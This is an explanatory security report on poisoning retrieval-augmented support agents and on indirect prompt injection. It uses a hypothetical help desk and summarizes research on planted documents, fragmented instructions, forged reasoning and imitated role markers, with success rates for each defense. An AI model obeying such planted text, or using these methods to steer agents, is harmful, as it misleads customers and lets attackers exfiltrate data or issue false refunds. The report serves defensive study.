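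Help-desk software makes this kind of copying easy. Zoho's *FAQs* describe a button that turns selected ticket messages, including incoming ones, into a draft article. Only support staff can see the draft until someone publishes it. But if Larkfield's search index included such drafts, Marek's agent could read them, because it runs with Marek's permissions. Zendesk can generate up to 40 draft articles from solved tickets for a company starting a help center.

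*Use content from conversations* (Sher) describes an Intercom feature that turns employees' conversations with customers into knowledge for its agent, Fin. Companies that use Fin choose the approval settings. An earlier version let them decide whether an employee's suggestion went to the agent immediately or waited for review. Immediate use saves work, but the employee who makes the suggestion is then the only person who checks it. AI agents can also write articles from tickets, which removes even that check.

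A reviewer who looks only at the finished draft will probably judge whether it is clear and plausible, and the false refund rule is both. To catch it, the reviewer needs to know that the rule came from a customer. Intercom shows the exact conversations that led to a suggested change, but the reviewer still has to open them and compare the claim with the actual policy.

### Permissions, separate indexes and labels

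In *RAG security*, a security consultant's guide, Schneider (2026) observes that teams spend hours checking what users type but accept documents unchecked as "all internal data". Schneider recommends accepting documents only from verified sources and recording what entered the knowledge base, when and from where.

Larkfield could start by limiting who may edit articles and requiring a second person to approve changes. This makes a stolen login less useful. These controls don't affect tickets, and they cover a partner's pages only if someone reviews each new version before the import. The approver may also miss text that is invisible on the page.

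Larkfield could also keep two search indexes, one for approved articles and one for tickets and outside pages. The agent would look up refund rules only in the approved index and use the other to find similar past problems. This would keep tickets from appearing alongside the real policy in search results. It wouldn't help if an employee had already copied the false rule into an approved article, or if the agent opened a ticket by number, which bypasses both indexes.

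Provenance labels can record a document's source and whether anyone has reviewed it. AWS lets a company store this information in a metadata file attached to each document. The metadata applies to the whole file, so a label such as "written by staff" would also cover a customer's paragraph inside it. Larkfield would need to label passages separately or give each article the trust level of its least trusted source. The second option would soon give most support articles a low rating, because they are based on tickets. Someone would have to check a claim independently before raising its rating. Labels also fail against a stolen account, because the record correctly identifies the account but not the person using it.

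### Deleting a poisoned document

When Larkfield discovers a poisoned document, deleting the original may not be enough. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, a deleted file stays searchable until the next sync. Zendesk's copies of outside pages have the same delay. If Larkfield deleted only the indexed passages, a later edit to the file could bring them back, because AWS reprocesses the whole document after a change.

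Copies are harder to find because the index links passages to the wiki page they came from, but the page has no link to the ticket that an employee pasted into it. Larkfield can search its articles, drafts and old replies for a distinctive phrase from the ticket, though this will miss a reworded copy. An embedding search can find some reworded copies, but it also returns many legitimate articles on the same subject, and someone at Larkfield has to read them all. If the software had saved the ticket's number whenever someone copied from it, Larkfield could look up the resulting articles directly.

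## How search selects a planted document

An employee pasted the attacker's false claim that Larkfield refunds failed payments without approval into an internal article. The claim has no effect until a search returns that article. A ticket that Marek opens by number enters the context without a search, but an article enters only if the search ranks it high enough against everything else in the knowledge base.

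### Cosine similarity and top-K retrieval

Search programs usually compare the embeddings of the query and each passage by their cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q and d are the embeddings of the query and the passage, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is higher when the two embeddings point in similar directions. With invented embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

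The program then returns the K passages with the highest scores, which is called top-K retrieval. A planted passage p gets in if

sim(q, p) > s_K

where s_K is the score of the Kth-best genuine passage. Suppose K is 5 and Marek's agent searches for the rules on refunding failed payments. Five genuine articles score 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.75. A planted passage that scores 0.30 stays out. One that scores 0.79 takes third place and pushes out the article at 0.75, which may be the one with the real rule. The score measures only how closely a passage matches the query, so a false passage can easily beat a true one.

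### Why search ignores most planted instructions

Chang and colleagues found that search never returned ordinary malicious text, which in their test was an instruction to give a fixed answer. They took 100 queries from each of 11 collections, ranging from news to scientific abstracts, planted one item per query and checked whether it reached the top five results. A command to an AI model has little in common with a question about taxes, for example, so their embeddings are far apart.

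The researchers therefore treated a planted text as two parts, one that carries the instruction and one that only raises the similarity score for a chosen query. Their program found the second part by repeatedly testing short pieces of text on the embedding model, without access to the model's internals or the documents in the collection. On seven collections, a piece of 5 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words) was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and retrieval typically exceeded 80%. Repeating the query in the planted text worked less well, reaching only about 20% on one of the harder collections.

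The part of a planted document that gets it retrieved also works with instructions it was not built for. In one test, attaching it to other instructions raised similarity from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. An attacker can change the instruction without starting again, at a cost of about $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's embedding service.

However, the attacker in these tests knew the target query. Larkfield's customers describe the same problem in many ways, and the agent may reword their questions before it searches, as agents did in Chang and colleagues' email tests. The optimized text still reached the top five nearly every time, but text that only repeated the user's question did so in just 56% of searches in one task.

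### Corpus competition and the choice of embedding model

The attack worked about as well on a collection of 5.4 million documents as on one of 36,000. Success depended more on how closely the genuine documents matched the query, which Chang and colleagues call corpus competition and measure by the score of the fifth-best genuine document (s_K in the formula above). In a medical collection where this score averaged about 0.64, every attack succeeded. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 when it failed.

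Larkfield can raise this barrier by writing several good articles about each common problem. It is most vulnerable on subjects it has barely covered, such as a new product or an unfamiliar error message. If only two articles cover a subject, search fills the other three places with loosely related passages, which a planted one can easily outrank.

The attacker also has to guess which embedding model the company uses. On a collection of financial questions, all eight models the researchers tested were vulnerable when the attacker prepared the text with the same model. But text prepared with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Text prepared with OpenAI's model reached the top five an average of 74% of the time across the eight models. Keeping the model's name secret may therefore help, although an attacker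 who can file many tickets can prepare each one for a different model.

### From retrieval to action

An attack can fail even when search returns the planted document. Chang and colleagues' test with the secret login keys used real messages from the Enron archive and ten common questions, with one planted email for each question. When GPT-4o worked alone, search returned the planted email every time, but the model sent out the keys in 2% to 4% of trials. In a team of agents that passed work to one another, the rate was 72%, or 80% when the email also repeated the user's question.

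The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from a teammate and never saw the email that prompted it. Since retrieval was perfect in both cases, the difference must have come from the later steps. These rates may not hold for current models, but the gap between them shows that a retrieval rate alone predicts little.

### Why a false policy needs no disobedient model

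A planted instruction works only if the model obeys someone it shouldn't, whereas the false refund rule works when Marek's agent does what Larkfield wants, which is to look up the rule and apply it. To reject the rule, the agent would need a reason to doubt it, such as a conflicting article or a sign that a customer wrote it.

A false statement may rank well in search without any optimization because it naturally resembles questions on the same topic, such as refunds for failed payments.

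*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known demonstration of such attacks. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants texts that must meet two conditions. Search must return the text for that question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the false answer when the text is in its context (the generation condition). Each text has one part for each condition. In the simpler version of the attack, the retrieval part is the target question itself, and the generation part is a false statement written by a language model.

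The tests used five planted texts for each of 100 questions per collection, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. The table shows the attack success rates with PaLM 2, an older Google model.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passages in the collection | 2.7 million | 5.2 million | 8.8 million |
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False statement only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
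| Question and false statement | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Question and false statement, against an agent that searches in steps | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The "false statement only" row is the most worrying for Larkfield because those texts contained nothing designed to raise their search ranking. They still often reached the top five because they were about the right subject, while Chang and colleagues' unaided instructions never did. An employee who copies a customer's mistaken explanation into an article could create much the same text by accident.

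But the high success rates depend on how many texts are planted and how many passages the system retrieves. With five planted texts and five retrieved passages, nearly everything the model read was false. When the system retrieved more than five passages, some were genuine and the success rate fell. The questions also had short factual answers, which are easier to replace than a long explanation.

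Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. According to Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), the planted text presents the false answer as a correction based on the latest data. Such a text would be hard to spot on a support desk, where policies change and a new article often should replace an old one.

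### A university assistant that gave false answers

In *Poison Attacks and Adversarial Prompts Against an Informed University Virtual Assistant* (2024), Fernandez, Neupane and colleagues tested BarkPlug, a chatbot that people used to get answers about Mississippi State University, where the researchers work. They added one doctored document to its campus data and asked it three questions, about a professor's research, financial aid and parking.

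When the researchers added a phrase linked to the planted document to the start of a question, search returned the document and BarkPlug gave a misleading answer. For example, it replaced the professor's research interests with topics in graph theory. Without the phrase, it answered correctly. The researchers used BERTScore to measure how similar the answers were in meaning to correct ones, and the scores fell by 18% to 35%. These percentages don't show how many answers were false, and three questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

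The attack also needed the user to type the trigger phrase. *MIRAGE* (2025), a paper on poisoning without such triggers, notes that an attacker can rarely arrange this in an open setting. But one of the phrases was "Late enrollment", which a student might well type. On a support desk, an attacker could choose the words of a common complaint, though the study didn't test whether customers would use them often enough.

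### Hybrid search and reranking

Many search systems combine embeddings with other methods. Hybrid search also counts shared keywords, and a reranker reorders the first results before they reach the model. Chang and colleagues didn't test hybrid search or reranking, but other researchers did in 2026.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two kinds of search in one score,

score(q, d) = α v(q, d) + (1 − α) b(q, d)

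where v is the embedding similarity, b is the keyword score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between them. The attacks used pairs of documents, optimized for embedding search, and both had to reach the top five. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, 19 of 50 attacks got both documents in when the system used embeddings alone. Hybrid search stopped all 50 at each of the three balances tested. When Thornton optimized the documents for keywords too, 20% to 44% got through, depending on the balance. That test had only 25 trials and a sample of 2,000 posts.

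Hybrid search gives much less protection against text that contains the user's own words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted documents that included the full query. One such document reached the top ten for every query in a collection of scientific claims and for 89% of queries in a medical one. Their hybrid system used an older method of comparing meanings, but a modern embedding model tested alone, with five planted documents per query, did no better.

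The attacker doesn't need to match the whole query. On longer queries, when five planted documents shared two randomly chosen words with the query, at least one of them reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. Larkfield's attacker can't know how a customer will phrase a question about a failed payment, but "refund", "failed" and "payment" are easy guesses. Hybrid search is therefore useful against text that matches only in the embedding model, but a plainly written false policy will match on both keywords and embeddings.

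Rerankers can help either the attacker or the defender. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven published attacks on a shopping assistant. The attacker edited the description of a product that would otherwise have ranked tenth. A search program picked ten products, a language model reordered them, and the same model then recommended three of the top five. Earlier tests had put the edited description straight into the model's context.

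The search stage filtered out about a fifth of the edited descriptions because the added text made them less relevant. A fixed command to recommend the product succeeded in 43.5% of tests without the search stage, but only about 15% with it. Attacks using strings of computer-optimized tokens fell below 2%. Persuasive text written by a language model did best, with the strongest version succeeding in 53.5% of tests. It gained from the search stage because it repeated the shopper's query.

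Tested without the search step, the reranker raised the attacks' success rate by 16.5 percentage points on average. The reranker was a language model that read the planted text, so the text could influence it too. Passing on only the top five products lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. All these tests used one small model, and the edited product already ranked near the top, so an attacker starting with an irrelevant ticket would find it harder to succeed.

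Some rerankers try to avoid near-duplicates. This may stop an attacker from filling all five places with copies of a planted document, but a single copy can be enough for the attack to work. Sung and colleagues found that planted documents reached the top ten just as often with such a reranker as without one.

### Looking for unusual text

A company can also try to remove planted passages after the search. One method measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Optimized strings often have high perplexity, but ordinary false sentences don't. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most of their planted texts also rejected many genuine ones. Chang and colleagues' planted texts had noticeably high perplexity at first, but a simple change lowered it below that of the genuine documents.

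Other filters look for known signs of an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard did well against the fixed command in Yin and colleagues' tests but missed almost all the persuasive text. After the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks, it reliably detected all seven kinds. But when only one document in ten was planted, about 29% of the documents it flagged were genuine. It was also trained and tested on the same kinds of attack, so a new kind might get past it.

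Published results for poisoning filters may be too optimistic for a similar reason. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations and confirmed that the planted text in eight of them contained the target question word for word. A filter can catch such text by detecting the repeated question, without detecting that the text is false. When they removed only the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, search still returned 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard, a published filter, missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

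These filters also remove genuine passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard wrongly rejected about 10% of them. If each rejection were independent, a search that returned five genuine passages would lose at least one of them about 41% of the time. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report this error rate for the threshold they used, so a company can't tell from them how much useful text it would lose.

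Sung and colleagues also measured how ordinary search suffers under a simple rule that rejects any document containing nearly all the query's words. The rule removed every planted document that repeated the full query. The quality of ordinary search results fell slightly on the scientific collection, from 0.465 to 0.440 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and by half on the medical collection, from 0.267 to 0.134. Larkfield would probably lose useful articles too, since help articles often have a customer's question as their title. A stricter rule that also rejected texts with only four of the query's words made ordinary search nearly useless on both collections.

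### Rewording the query

A company can have a language model reword a question before the search, so that a text an attacker prepared for one wording may not match the new one. This requires an extra model call and does not reliably stop attacks. In three tests of PoisonedRAG, it lowered the success rate only from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93%, and from 91% to 79%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test in which rewording lowered an attack's success rate from 20% to 17% but also lowered the accuracy of the system's answers from 64% to 58%.

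Chang and colleagues found that rewording the query usually reduced retrieval of their planted text by less than 10%. The reduction disappeared when they prepared the text for several wordings at once. Rewording helps even less against the false refund rule, because the rule is relevant to refund queries however the agent phrases them.

### Combining answers from separate passages

RobustRAG accepts that some bad passages will get through and limits how much each can affect the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer the question once for each passage, without seeing the others. In one version, a program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps a keyword if its count is at least

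μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again. For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers, μ is 2, so a false word that appears in only one answer drops out.

This design allows a mathematical guarantee. For each test question, the researchers worked out every set of keywords that could survive if an attacker controlled one of the ten passages, and checked the resulting answers. On a set of questions about current events, one version was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly whatever text that passage contained, even if the attacker knew the whole system. Without an attack, that version answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. In tests, attack success rates fell from over 90% to about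 10%.

The guarantee covers only a limited number of bad passages, and the useful genuine passages must outnumber them. Web searches often meet this condition because many sites repeat the same fact, but a company may have only one article about refunds. Suppose the model extracts one rule from that article and another from the false one, and outputs "I don't know" for the other eight passages. Then n is 2 and μ is 0.4, so the keywords from both rules survive and the final step has to choose between them. The method also needs eleven model calls instead of one, and it protects only the wording of an answer, not any refund the agent then issues.

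ReliabilityRAG, a later system, looks for the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another, and can also factor in how reliable each document is. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt its contradiction check and found that their version rejected 42% of genuine documents and took about seven seconds per query on an ordinary desktop processor. If there is one true refund policy and one false one, neither has a majority, so the system would need information about which source is more reliable.

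### Giving some sources more weight

Larkfield could multiply each similarity score by a weight for the passage's source,

score(q, d) = w_s × sim(q, d)

where w_s might be 1 for approved articles and 0.8 for tickets. A planted ticket at 0.79 would then score 0.63 and fall below the genuine article at 0.75. This costs almost nothing to compute and doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. But a customer's correct description of a new fault, with a similarity of 0.90, would score 0.72 and stay out as well. A ticket could also still get in on a subject with few approved articles, so the weight offers no guarantee.

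The weights are only as reliable as the provenance labels they are based on. For example, the refund claim that an employee pasted into an approved article gets the full weight of 1. Preferring newer documents might make the problem worse, because an attacker can present a false rule as an update. Xiang and colleagues left timestamps and search rank out of their defense because an attacker can manipulate both.

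A system could instead adjust its trust in each source as reviewers find errors. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed defenses and found none that did this with a defined way to feed the reviewers' findings back into the system. They built one but do not claim that it detects poisoned documents, because in their test data a document's source already revealed whether it was planted. Larkfield's data would be harder to sort, since the same customer can file both honest and false tickets.

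## Why models follow instructions found in data

Marek's agent receives Larkfield's instructions, his request and any ticket or article as one sequence of tokens. Nothing forces the model to treat some tokens as commands and others as data, so whether it follows a planted instruction depends on what it learned in training.

Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, but operating systems enforce a separation between them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares a language model to a computer without that enforcement. The paper proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in the same numerical space and nothing else separates them. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

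### What role markers do

Developers use special markers to give each part of the context a role, such as system (the operator's standing instructions), user, or tool (the results of tool calls). Well-written software prevents a ticket from ending its tool section and opening a real user section. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) assume this protection but point out that attackers can still write imitation markers that fool the model. Software that protects the real markers therefore still can't make the model respect the roles they assign.

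Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers affect what happens inside four models. They put the same passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles and recorded the numbers each model computed as it processed them. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from those numbers. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

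Next, the researchers put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. The classifier should have identified them as tool output, but depending on the model, it gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" no more than 20%. The style of the text affected the models more than the markers did.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. The researchers hid a command to send out a secret file in web pages, introduced it in 212 ways, and asked an agent to summarize the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. All of the top 5% of scores came from introductions that claimed the user had written the command.

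An introduction might also persuade a model for other reasons, so this correlation doesn't prove that role confusion caused the failures. A test on requests for harmful content gives better evidence. The researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, and 61% of attacks succeeded. When they reworded the text to remove the model's typical style but kept its argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

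### Requests that the agent should follow

Marek's agent can't ignore every instruction in its data, because Marek wants it to follow some of them. For example, an article about failed payments may list three steps: check the card's expiry date, retry the charge, and then write to the customer. If an attacker adds a fourth step to the article, it looks like the other three.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a system has to find the instructions in its data and then decide whether to follow each one. False data can also end up in a tool call, such as when an agent ignores every command in a ticket but copies a false account number from it into a refund.

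*AlignSentinel* (2026) sorts text into three categories: text without instructions, instructions that fit the task, and instructions that conflict with it. Many detectors sort text only into harmless and malicious. The three categories suit a support desk better, but they require a clearly defined task. "Deal with ticket 4131" is so broad that almost any request in the ticket could seem to fit.

### Forms of planted instruction

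The simplest planted instruction is an open command to ignore earlier instructions and do something else. Leading models have learned in training to recognize many of these commands. An attacker can instead present the action as company policy or as a step needed to finish the repair. The model then has less reason to object, because the action appears to help with Marek's request.

Planted text can also imitate a trusted source. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, it worked in at most 2% of trials on most models and 26% on one. Adding forged reasoning that justified the command raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In their tests on harmful requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

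### Instructions split into fragments

An attacker may be able to split an instruction across separate pieces of text. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided each malicious instruction into two fragments and placed them in long, unrelated text. A separate cue prompted the agent to combine the fragments but didn't mention the action or its target. A program then ran the agent up to 129 times per attack, scoring how close each attempt came to the attacker's goal and revising the wording.

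The tests covered seven models on simulated email, GitHub and Slack tasks, with 81 combinations of task and attacker goal per model. The attacker's goals were to steal data, delete it or damage someone's reputation. With about 8,000 tokens of unrelated text, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average. Complete instructions refined by the same program succeeded 32.8% of the time, and fragments without refinement only 5.1%. Results ranged from 8.6% on the most resistant model to 91.4% on the least resistant.

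On the four models where the attack had gained most, fragments succeeded 75.3% of the time with the long, unrelated text and never without it. Complete instructions succeeded slightly less often with the text (25.3%) than without it (29.3%). The cue alone never worked, so the agents needed information from the fragments.

In another test, the fragments arrived in separate tool results. The average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of unrelated text and 47.6% with 16,000, although the researchers also repeated each fragment three times and added an introduction. At Larkfield, an attacker could put the fragments in different tickets, and a filter that checks one ticket at a time would never process the whole instruction.

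But all the pieces would have to reach the same context, which is harder than getting the agent to read one ticket. The attacker in these tests could also watch the agent's tool calls while refining the attack. Larkfield's attacker can't do that, but could practice on a similar agent, as Zenity did with its copy of McKinsey's agent. Lee and colleagues left tests against stronger defenses for later work.

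### Using a harmless conversation

Suppose Ines copies an outside bookkeeper into her ticket, and Marek replies that her last refund failed. Someone who has broken into the bookkeeper's mailbox can read the exchange and later send Larkfield a message that cites the failed refund as a reason to pay a different account. The agent can confirm from the ticket that the refund failed, but that doesn't authorize the payment.

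*ContextLure* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) studies an attack in which the attacker can read an earlier, harmless conversation but can't change it, and can plant one message later. The attacker picks a detail from the conversation, such as a deadline or a failed attempt, and uses it to make the malicious action seem important or urgent. The researchers used a language model to write these short conversations, basing them on customer-service and other task dialogues and leaving a task unfinished in each.

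On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against one model, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attack. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rates were 87.3% and 40.8%. The paper's abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo, but in the results tables that number is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed during the attack. The attack beat the best earlier attack in the comparison by only 1.5 percentage points on each benchmark.

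The persuasive wording seems to matter more than the details borrowed from the conversation. In a separate comparison without defenses, the full attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 38.0% without the borrowed details and 29.5% without the persuasive rewriting. Under two of the five defenses tested, the attack did slightly better without the borrowed details. The researchers give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

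### Marking retrieved text as data

Three common defenses are marking untrusted text, training the model to give it less authority, and screening it with a separate detector. Most published results come from tests with fixed attacks. Ye and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target often reach success rates near 100%, even against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Spotlighting, introduced in 2024, changes untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. *RAISED* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which software puts a marker before and after every tool result and adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to follow anything between the markers. Other versions alter or encode the text itself. *MetaPI* (2026) uses a new random marker for each run, so an attacker can't include the matching marker in a ticket written beforehand. Spotlighting needs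 no training or extra model calls.

The protection is modest. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports tests on three models. Each number in the table is an attack success rate.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting with markers | Repeating the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
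| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

Repeating the user's request after the tool result worked better than markers on all three models. In Han and colleagues' tests, markers reduced the full attack's success rate from 44.6% to 27.6%, the smallest reduction among the five defenses.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal reason for this weakness. Suppose the software applies a reversible marking m to a text x. For any model f that reacts to unmarked text in some way, there is another model g such that

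g(m(x)) = f(x)

Since g reacts to the marked text exactly as f reacts to the original, marking alone guarantees nothing. The system is secure if the model never follows instructions in marked text, but that is an assumption about the model.

Spotlighting also helps little against an article that contains a planted step. *PARSE* (2026) observes that marking gives no signal when the attacker's text imitates the rest of the document. The markers surround the whole article, so the real steps and the planted one carry the same label. An agent that strictly obeyed the warning would ignore all of them.

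More recently, researchers have tried to make the markers stronger. *LTBD* (2026) adds four markers and trains only their numerical representations. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses reserved tokens that ordinary text can't produce, and trains the model to carry out only the passage that an explicit pointer selects. A pointer could distinguish between two passages with the same role, but something still has to choose the right one.

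### Training models to rank their sources

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and tool results come last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets of acceptable responses. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the roles from highest to lowest:

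B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if this set is not empty
B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, and B_i is the set of responses that are still acceptable once those instructions are taken into account. The model ignores a lower-ranking instruction when it conflicts with a higher one.

Many planted instructions don't conflict with any other instruction. If Marek asks for a reply to ticket 4131 and the ticket contains an instruction to include Ines's report, one reply can satisfy both. A literal reading of the rule allows the agent to include the report unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. To prevent this, Larkfield's standing instructions would have to state that one customer's ticket can't authorize the use of another customer's records.

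Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a program could check whether the response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, an attacking model wrote conflicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. The model's average helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.77 when it was trained with these requests and 0.61 without them.

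Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. In addition, 127 paid participants attacked the models and could refine their attempts. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, and to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the output. They attacked the simple tasks used in training, so the rates may not hold for a support agent with dozens of tools.

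StruQ and SecAlign, two methods published in 2025, teach models to treat data as data. StruQ gives untrusted data its own section of the prompt and trains the model on prompts in that format. SecAlign adds pairs of responses. Its training program takes an ordinary request with some data, inserts an unrelated instruction into the data, and prepares a good response y_w that answers the real request and a bad response y_l that follows the inserted one. Training then reduces the loss

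L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where x is the prompt with the inserted instruction, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training weighs changes from the original model. The loss falls when the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

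Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign, despite good early results, made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of these tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. The training program had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in many agent tasks is the user's actual request.

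Their replacement, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half the inserted instructions at the beginning of the data and trains on the original model's own responses. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose to 84.5%. The researchers couldn't fully explain that rise, and it was specific to this model. In three other models, task completion fell by about one to two percentage points.

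Attackers who know the model's weights can still defeat the training. In a test that didn't involve agent tasks, such an attack succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The tests also didn't include instructions spread over several untrusted messages, like those in *Divide and Inject*. Three successors from 2026, SecPO, SecOPD and *RAISED*, use other training methods to improve resistance to planted instructions.

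Chen and colleagues also assume that the system knows which text it should obey. They offer no protection when the agent has to decide this itself, as Marek's agent does for almost every ticket.

### Separate detectors

A detector is usually a small classifier that scores each tool result before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the task. Some detectors remove only the suspicious passage. *MetaPI* describes one called PromptArmor, which asks a language model to quote that passage and then deletes it. Detectors are easy to add because the company doesn't have to change the agent or its model.

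A detector's benchmark score is a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, on AgentDojo, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. For τ-bench, Liu added attacks to product names, which outside sellers could plausibly write. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. The table shows the share of attacks that each of three detectors caught.

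| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The form of the training examples seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training data included complete BIPIA examples, while Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembles an agent's inputs. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attack texts used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught those attacks no more often than ones that weren't in its training data.

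False alarms are a serious problem too. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged a message saying only that a password had been updated, and it would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. On the customer-service data, false alarm rates ranged from zero to 93.1%, and Horizon-Labs flagged only 0.7% of the harmless text. Most of that text came from database records, whereas Larkfield's tickets are full of requests, so even a good detector might raise more false alarms on them.

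Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can flag far more harmless results than attacks. Suppose Larkfield's agent reads 10,000 tool results in a day, 10 of which contain attacks, and the detector catches 80% of them. It will flag 8 attacks and about 100 harmless results. Someone then has to check all the flagged results, or the agent will fail to help many honest customers.

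A detector had a similar drawback in the tests of tool-result parsing. It reduced attack success on the same three models to between 4.1% and 6.3%, much lower than with spotlighting, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.5% to 37.1% on Qwen3 32B. In Han and colleagues' tests, a detector cut the full attack's success rate from 44.6% to 6.2%, and the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks than it had without a defense. The effect on ordinary tasks therefore depends heavily on the detector and the task.

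A detector could also use the user's request to judge whether an instruction belongs. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the request along with each tool result. The models caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks at the same false alarm rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did.

None of these defenses is designed to catch the false refund rule. As *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) explains, a model trained with SecAlign processes a false claim as data, as intended, so Marek's agent would still use the rule in its answer.

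### A layered defense for chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues combined several of these methods in a defense for customer-support chatbots. One layer checks the user's message with a list of known attack phrases and a small classifier. Another labels the operator's instructions, retrieved passages and user's message by source, gives the model rules for ranking them, and scans the passages for obvious commands. The last layer checks the response for leaked instructions, harmful content and unusual changes in the chatbot's manner.

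The researchers tested every combination of layers on the same three older models. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless questions that the defense blocked or altered.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Message check | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source ranking | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Response check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Message check and source ranking | 31.5% | 5.8% |
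| Message and response checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source ranking and response check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

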